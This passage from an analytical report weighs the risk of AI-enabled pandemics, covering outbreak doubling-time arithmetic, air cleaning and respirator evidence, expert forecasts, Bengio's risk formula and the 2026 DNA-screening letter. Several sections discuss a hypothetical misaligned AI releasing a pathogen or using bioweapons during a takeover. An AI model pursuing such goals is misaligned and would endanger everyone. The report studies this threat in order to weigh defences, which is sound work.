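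A vaccine also has to reach people in time. RAND's *The New Bioweapons* estimates that three in four Americans had caught COVID-19 by the end of 2022, two years after the first vaccines. It credits vaccines and lockdowns with slowing the virus but not stopping it. When China ended its strict controls in December 2022, more than a billion people there caught the virus within six weeks. The vaccines still saved many lives because they protected against severe illness better than against infection. A more lethal virus that spread as easily would have left much less room for delay. AI could help plan deliveries and find areas with too few doses, but it has not been shown to get reluctant people vaccinated much faster.

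### The race against spread

An outbreak that keeps growing at the same rate takes a fixed number of days to double. Going from 100 infections to a million is a ten-thousandfold increase, which takes about 13.3 doublings:

days to reach a million = doubling time × log₂(10,000) ≈ doubling time × 13.3

| Doubling time | Infections reach a million | Infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Day 40 | More than the world's population, if growth never slowed |
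| 10 days | Day 133 | About 102,000 |

Suppose work on a vaccine starts when there are 100 infections and takes 100 days. If infections double every ten days, the vaccine would be ready while the outbreak was still fairly small. If they double every three days, they would reach a million 60 days before the vaccine was ready. Real growth would slow as people became immune or stayed at home, but the vaccine would still come too late to prevent a huge epidemic. Meeting the 100 Days Mission's target would therefore help much less against fast-spreading diseases than against slower ones.

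Starting with 100 infections also favors the defenders, because an outbreak that small may go unnoticed. If they first detect it at 10,000 infections, and infections double every three days, the disease will already have spread for 20 more days.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional exercise in which extremists release an engineered virus. Cases rise from 54,712 to 363,333 in four weeks, doubling about every ten days. AI speeds up work on a vaccine, but vaccination does not begin until a year later, after 60 million deaths. A vaccine ready in 100 days might also have come too late, since another 100 days of growth at the early rate would have brought the total to around 370 million cases. The organisers chose the figures in the exercise, so it is not evidence of how much time AI would save. It does show that people who plan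 for pandemics can imagine most of the deaths still happening when AI speeds up vaccine research.

Measures that reduce transmission buy time even if they leave the reproduction number, R, above 1. When each round of infection takes a fixed number of days, the doubling time is:

doubling time = days per round × ln 2 ÷ ln R

A disease with an R of 3 and five days between rounds of infection doubles about every 3.2 days and goes from 100 infections to a million in about 42 days. If cleaner air and masks halve R to 1.5, it doubles every 8.5 days and takes about 114 days to reach a million. This gives defenders ten more weeks while the outbreak continues, enough for a 100-day vaccine to arrive before the millionth infection.

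This strongly favours protection that is already working when the outbreak starts. Filters already installed in a school cut transmission from the first day, even if nobody has noticed the disease yet. If the school orders them only after the alarm, most pupils may have been exposed by the time the filters arrive.

### Masks, filters and ultraviolet light

The time gained from this protection depends on how well it works in everyday use, where its measured effects are generally smaller than in the laboratory.

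A good respirator protects its wearer very well. An N95 mask must filter out at least 95% of the particles in a standard test, and US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted one reduces the wearer's exposure tenfold. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters cost more at first, but they can last for years and are easier to stockpile. But respirators don't help if people don't wear them. In a randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged people to use them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by roughly a tenth. The trial probably understates what good respirators could do in a frightening epidemic, because most of the masks were surgical ones and more than half of the people still didn't wear them properly.

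Filters ask less of people. In a ventilated room, a filter or lamp that adds *e* air changes per hour to the existing *v* leaves this share of the original particles in the air:

share left = *v* ÷ (*v* + *e*)

Adding six air changes per hour from portable filters to a classroom that already has three would therefore cut the number of infectious particles to about a third. Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues tested portable filters on a COVID-19 ward in a hospital in Cambridge, England. They found the virus in the air on most days with the filters off, but on none of the five days with the filters running. The study was small and did not show that fewer people became infected. Portable filters for a room typically cost a few hundred dollars, plus electricity and replacement parts. They can also be noisy, so staff may turn them off.

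Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) can clean air much faster than most filters. It inactivates microbes but hardly penetrates living skin, so lamps may be able to run while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber with three air changes per hour. Five lamps lowered the level of live bacteria by 98.4%. Ventilation alone would have needed 184 more air changes per hour to match that, since going from 3 to 187 would leave about 1.6% of the bacteria (3 ÷ 187).

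An experiment like this shows what the lamps can do to bacteria in air, but not how many infections they would prevent among people who can also infect each other in close conversation, at meals and at home. The lamps produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals indoors, so rooms still need ventilation. Evidence on long-term exposure is limited. The lamps are also expensive, so fitting them in most public buildings would be a major project.

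A trial in Australian care homes had less encouraging results for disease. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas and compared respiratory infections with the units on and off. The main analysis showed no clear reduction. Another analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections per week, which is worthwhile for frail people but far below 98%. Residents may have infected one another in bedrooms, which had no units, or caught infections from staff at close range.

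Nobody has shown that transmission can be cut across a whole town by a factor of 10 to 20, the reduction Vitalik Buterin suggests several measures could achieve together. The laboratory results show that very clean air is technically possible, but a large trial that treated homes, schools, buses and workplaces together would be far more informative than another test in a sealed room.

AI has contributed little to any of these results. It might help engineers find cheaper lamps or quieter filters, but the obstacles are mostly money, installation and people's reluctance to use the equipment. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2022), a privately funded group of former senior American policymakers, already included better protective equipment and less transmission inside buildings among its priorities. Most schools and offices still have neither far-UVC lamps nor a stock of respirators.

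### Whether governments would be ready

Participants in ten RAND exercises on an AI-enabled pandemic named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). The exercises involved 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

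The way diseases spread supports their view. If infections double every three days, noticing an outbreak nine days sooner means the response starts with an eighth as many. But early warning only helps if governments act on it, and the participants disagreed about what to do. Their advice depended on whether they thought AI made biological threats somewhat worse or completely different, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to concentrate on dangerous groups. The ranking also reflects people's judgement in a fictional crisis about human misuse, so it is weak evidence about which measure would work best against a misaligned AI.

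The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its plan for preventing pandemics. The Commission wants investment in AI that spots unusual disease patterns in people, animals and plants, and in AI that helps develop tests and treatments. It also wants secure facilities where experts can test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, and better ways to trace an engineered pathogen to its source, including hidden marks in AI-generated sequences.

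Nearly every item on that list is a request for funding. The Commission says that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the ability to evaluate AI models for biological risk, and that no federal rule requires developers to do so before releasing a model. It also wants the datasets, test sites and experts in place before a crisis. That is sensible, because an AI trained to recognise outbreaks is of little use if hospitals and laboratories do not send it data. But the assessment is mostly a plan, and it gives few figures for how much faster AI would make any part of the response.

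Experts at a March 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached a similar conclusion about technology but were more pessimistic about government. Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Biosecurity 2026* that the technologies needed for a strong defence are "now largely available" but that nobody has combined them into a working system. The United States has also left the World Health Organization and shut down several of its own biosecurity bodies, including the White House body that coordinated this work. Many of the experts considered the country more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before.

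## Expert forecasts and the size of the threat

Researchers have asked AI experts, biologists and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and the answers range from about 0.01% to more than 20%. Much of the variation arises because the questions cover different events over different periods. None of the researchers asked how likely a misaligned AI is to use a pathogen.

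### A survey of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi survey in late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts estimated the severity only of risks in their own field. They considered the five years to late 2030, first assuming that governments and companies continue as they are, then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Three of the 24 risks in the survey are relevant to pathogens.

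| Risk | Source of the harm | Chance of catastrophe, current practice | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make or use weapons, including biological ones | 21.0% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities such as weapons development, whether the cause is misuse, misalignment or malfunction | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | AI systems pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |

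The experts did not estimate the chance of an AI-made plague. A misaligned AI that released a virus could count under dangerous capabilities or under misalignment, but neither 12% figure isolates that case. The dangerous capabilities figure also includes cyberattacks, which could count as catastrophes through financial damage alone. Axios quoted both figures in its article about killer pathogens, so a reader could easily mistake 12% for the experts' estimate of the chance of such a plague. Axios itself says the scenario is not likely.

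The numbers also may not be reliable as frequencies. Even with pragmatic efforts, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures like this, because the risks probably overlap and nobody estimated the total. They describe the results as summaries of belief and point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, rather than one million, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

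### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology and 22 top general forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

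The researchers then asked how that forecast would change if AI gained certain abilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, the median expert's figure rose to 1.5%. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

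After o3 had matched the virologists, the institute surveyed another 77 people, and their median estimate was again 0.3% a year rather than 1.5%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The question in this survey was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different people, but it suggests that experts may overestimate how much a test result will change their views.

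The 77 forecasters had also predicted the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7%, a much smaller increase than the one in novices' chance of success, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

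Williams and colleagues asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to get round their restrictions and the law required DNA synthesis firms to screen customers and orders. If the annual risk stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 12% without these safeguards and 4% with them.

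Only part of that reduction would apply to a misaligned AI, since screening might catch its orders but restrictions on users would not restrain it. It is also unclear whether the forecasts include such an AI. Parry and colleagues define "human-caused" to cover accidental and deliberate releases, so a laboratory leak unrelated to AI would count, but they do not explain how forecasters should treat a release by an AI that nobody had told to attack.

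### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier work on extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. For the biological questions, the institute defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

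The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%. The median biorisk expert put it at 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. The institute had recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so their estimate may be higher than that of a wider group of biosecurity specialists. The superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions about the near future, so it is limited evidence for the accuracy of their forecasts to 2100.

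All the groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Many forecasters doubted that biological weapons had much strategic value, because attackers can't aim them and have easier ways to kill. One struggled to see why a state would use them on a mass scale when it had bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons. This reasoning applies less to an attacker that wants to kill most people.

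The experts expected more deaths from pathogens overall than the other group did, which is hard to explain because both groups gave fairly similar forecasts for particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or terrorists. The institute suggests that the experts may have had other causes in mind, "such as the intentional release of a pathogen by an AI". Some of the experts' 1% may therefore reflect the risk this report examines, but it is impossible to tell how much.

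### The nearest question

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question did not mention how this would happen. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, so these estimates depend heavily on who is asked.

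Another part of the 2023 survey asked about a closer scenario, in which an AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, for example because "it develops and uses powerful weapons" (wording reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*). Those weapons could include missiles as well as pathogens, and the researchers rated their concern instead of giving a probability. For comparison, 73% reported substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The misaligned AI scenario was not among the top five concerns, so its figure was 71% or lower.

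Attempts to use tests of AI systems to calculate the risk have the same gap. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the annual chance of an epidemic, but the attacker in its model is a lone terrorist.

### Bengio's formula with numbers

Without a direct forecast, one can estimate the risk from its parts, using a formula that Bengio suggested. It multiplies the chance of affordable superhuman AI (A), the chance of misuse (B) or misalignment (C) or both, and the chance that defence fails (1 − D, where D is the chance that it succeeds). If A, B, C and D are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, the risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) × 0.2 = 0.044, or 4.4%. These values are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which affect the risk most.

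| Change to the example | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Defence succeeds half the time (D = 0.5) | 11% |
| No misalignment (C = 0) | 2% |
| No misuse (B = 0) | 3% |
| Misuse and misalignment overlap as much as possible | 3% |
| Misuse and misalignment never occur together | 5% |

The formula assumes that misuse and misalignment are independent, but they probably are not, since a careless world would be prone to both. With these values, the result stays between 3% and 5% without that assumption, while weakening the defence raises it to 11%.

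A more serious simplification is that misuse and misalignment face the same defence. Police, laws and model restrictions were designed with human attackers in mind. If defence succeeded 80% of the time against misuse but only 50% against a misaligned AI, and the outcomes were independent, the risk would be about 9%:

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5)] = 0.092

Bengio's formula covers every kind of catastrophe, including severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as mass death, so none of these results is the probability of a plague. A biological version would need the share of attacks that use a pathogen and the chance of stopping that kind of attack. Anyone adapting the formula would also have to decide whether to keep Bengio's assumption that there will be no relevant change in regulation. He proposed polling experts and averaging the formula's result over the full spread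 of their answers, which is sensible when the inputs are this uncertain.

### Does misalignment add much to the case?

Some people think human misuse is reason enough to treat AI-enabled biology as a catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, says bioweapons are the new destructive technology that concerns it most, and its argument assumes only that some people have bad intentions. It expects companies and governments to control the most capable AI, so it worries about arms races between states as well as terrorism. On this view, a government that doubts AI will ever have dangerous goals should still pay for detection and screening.

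That is a sound argument for those measures, but misalignment still affects the size of the risk and which safeguards work. In the example above, removing misalignment cuts the risk by more than half.

Others think biology is a small part of AI risk, because a system able to take over would have many ways to do it. Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's quick takes*, puts existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She guesses that the biological figure includes people misusing AI but excludes a misaligned AI that uses bioweapons during a takeover, so dividing one figure by the other would not give biology's share of AI risk.

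A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI bio cannot be half of AI catastrophe risk, right?*, estimated how much of the risk of an AI catastrophe involves biology. It took forecasts from the website Metaculus about the causes of a global catastrophe, which added up to 132%, and treated the extra 32 points as overlap between causes. It then assumed that about half of the 27% for biology would also count as AI, which made biology almost half of all AI risk, a result the post called suspiciously high. The extra 32 points may instead reflect disagreement among forecasters, because different people answered the different questions. The assumption of one-half also had no data behind it.

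One commenter replied that closing off one method would be irrelevant against a superintelligence that wants to kill everyone. Another asked which methods would be more successful than pathogens. The answer was that any of a large number might work, but it included no examples. Chin noticed the same lack of physical detail in arguments about takeover generally. The first commenter's argument is persuasive for an AI with effectively unlimited resources, but much less so for a weaker AI, which might have only a few options and could lose the best of them.

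This is why some people favour protection against pathogens whichever threat they fear more. *Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk* points out that a pathogen has to infect a human body, whereas an AI could attack computers, infrastructure or the economy. The post uses this difference to argue against treating the two risks alike, but the difference also suggests that disease is easier to block. Cotra reaches a similar conclusion despite her numbers. She thinks many generalists should move from AI safety to biosecurity, because biosecurity is more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem.

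The argument depends on the protection being fairly cheap and working outside the laboratory, and the evidence for air cleaning and far-UVC lamps is still limited. The protection also wouldn't make people safe from a misaligned AI in general. But Cotra's position shows that someone can consider biology a small share of the danger and still a good use of additional money.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics first question the quality of the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on chatbots that supply information and on specialised AI tools that help design biological material. It found that the studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. The review is old for this field, but the largest laboratory trial since then also supports the sceptics, as it found no clear benefit for novices.

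Most forecasters in the 2022 tournament started from a historical rate of zero for most questions about biological weapons, because no past attack had met the questions' conditions. Transformer reports that experts doubt even the most brilliant virologists could use the AI models of early 2026 to build a lethal, highly contagious pathogen to order. A reply to the post about biology's share of AI risk called it very implausible that AI below human level would help anyone find something ten times worse than natural diseases.

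Many sceptics worry that AI distracts from ordinary public health. Manheim told Transformer that the "vast majority" of useful measures against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that money would do the most good if spent on the basic gaps in biosecurity and biodefence. The United States had just made deep cuts to its health agencies, which would weaken the response to any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

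A sceptic could extend all of this to misaligned AI. Nobody has seen an AI pursue a pathogen for its own ends, and nobody has produced a forecast of it. People who fear it therefore have to rely on arguments about motives and on tests that didn't involve biology, and any precise probability for this threat is a guess.

The sceptics are most convincing about novices with chatbots. Their case is weaker for well-equipped states and for AI systems much more capable than today's, because past cases would probably be lacking there whether the danger was large or small. The forecasters' mistakes don't all support the sceptics either. Experts expected too much from AI in the laboratory trial. But they also expected it to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test, so it would be wrong to correct their forecasts only downwards.

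### The June 2026 letter

Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA is the one proposal that has united many of these people. The chief executives of four AI companies and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed the open letter of 4 June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter.

The letter asks Congress to pass a law that year requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, and those that make the machines that print them, to screen both orders and customers. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat that got past the screening. The signatories argue that attackers who know this will be less likely to try.

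Press coverage made the letter sound more alarming than it is. In the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, the executives warn that AI is making it too easy to create bioweapons. The letter describes a "real possibility" that barriers will erode, and its case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. That helps to explain why Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed it. Drew Endy, who considers the effect of today's chatbots fairly limited, also signed.

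The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signers agree about screening, but poor evidence that AI company leaders expect a misaligned AI to release a plague. The letter is about "bad actors" and does not discuss an AI with goals of its own. The AI executives also had little to lose by signing, since the new duties would fall mainly on DNA companies, although leaders of several DNA companies signed too.

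A law would still need enforcement. In *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* (The Scientist), a signatory warns that a regulation without audits or penalties is merely voluntary, and argues for a single federal standard because buyers could get around rules that vary by state. The White House policy of November 2026 has penalties but does not cover privately funded buyers.
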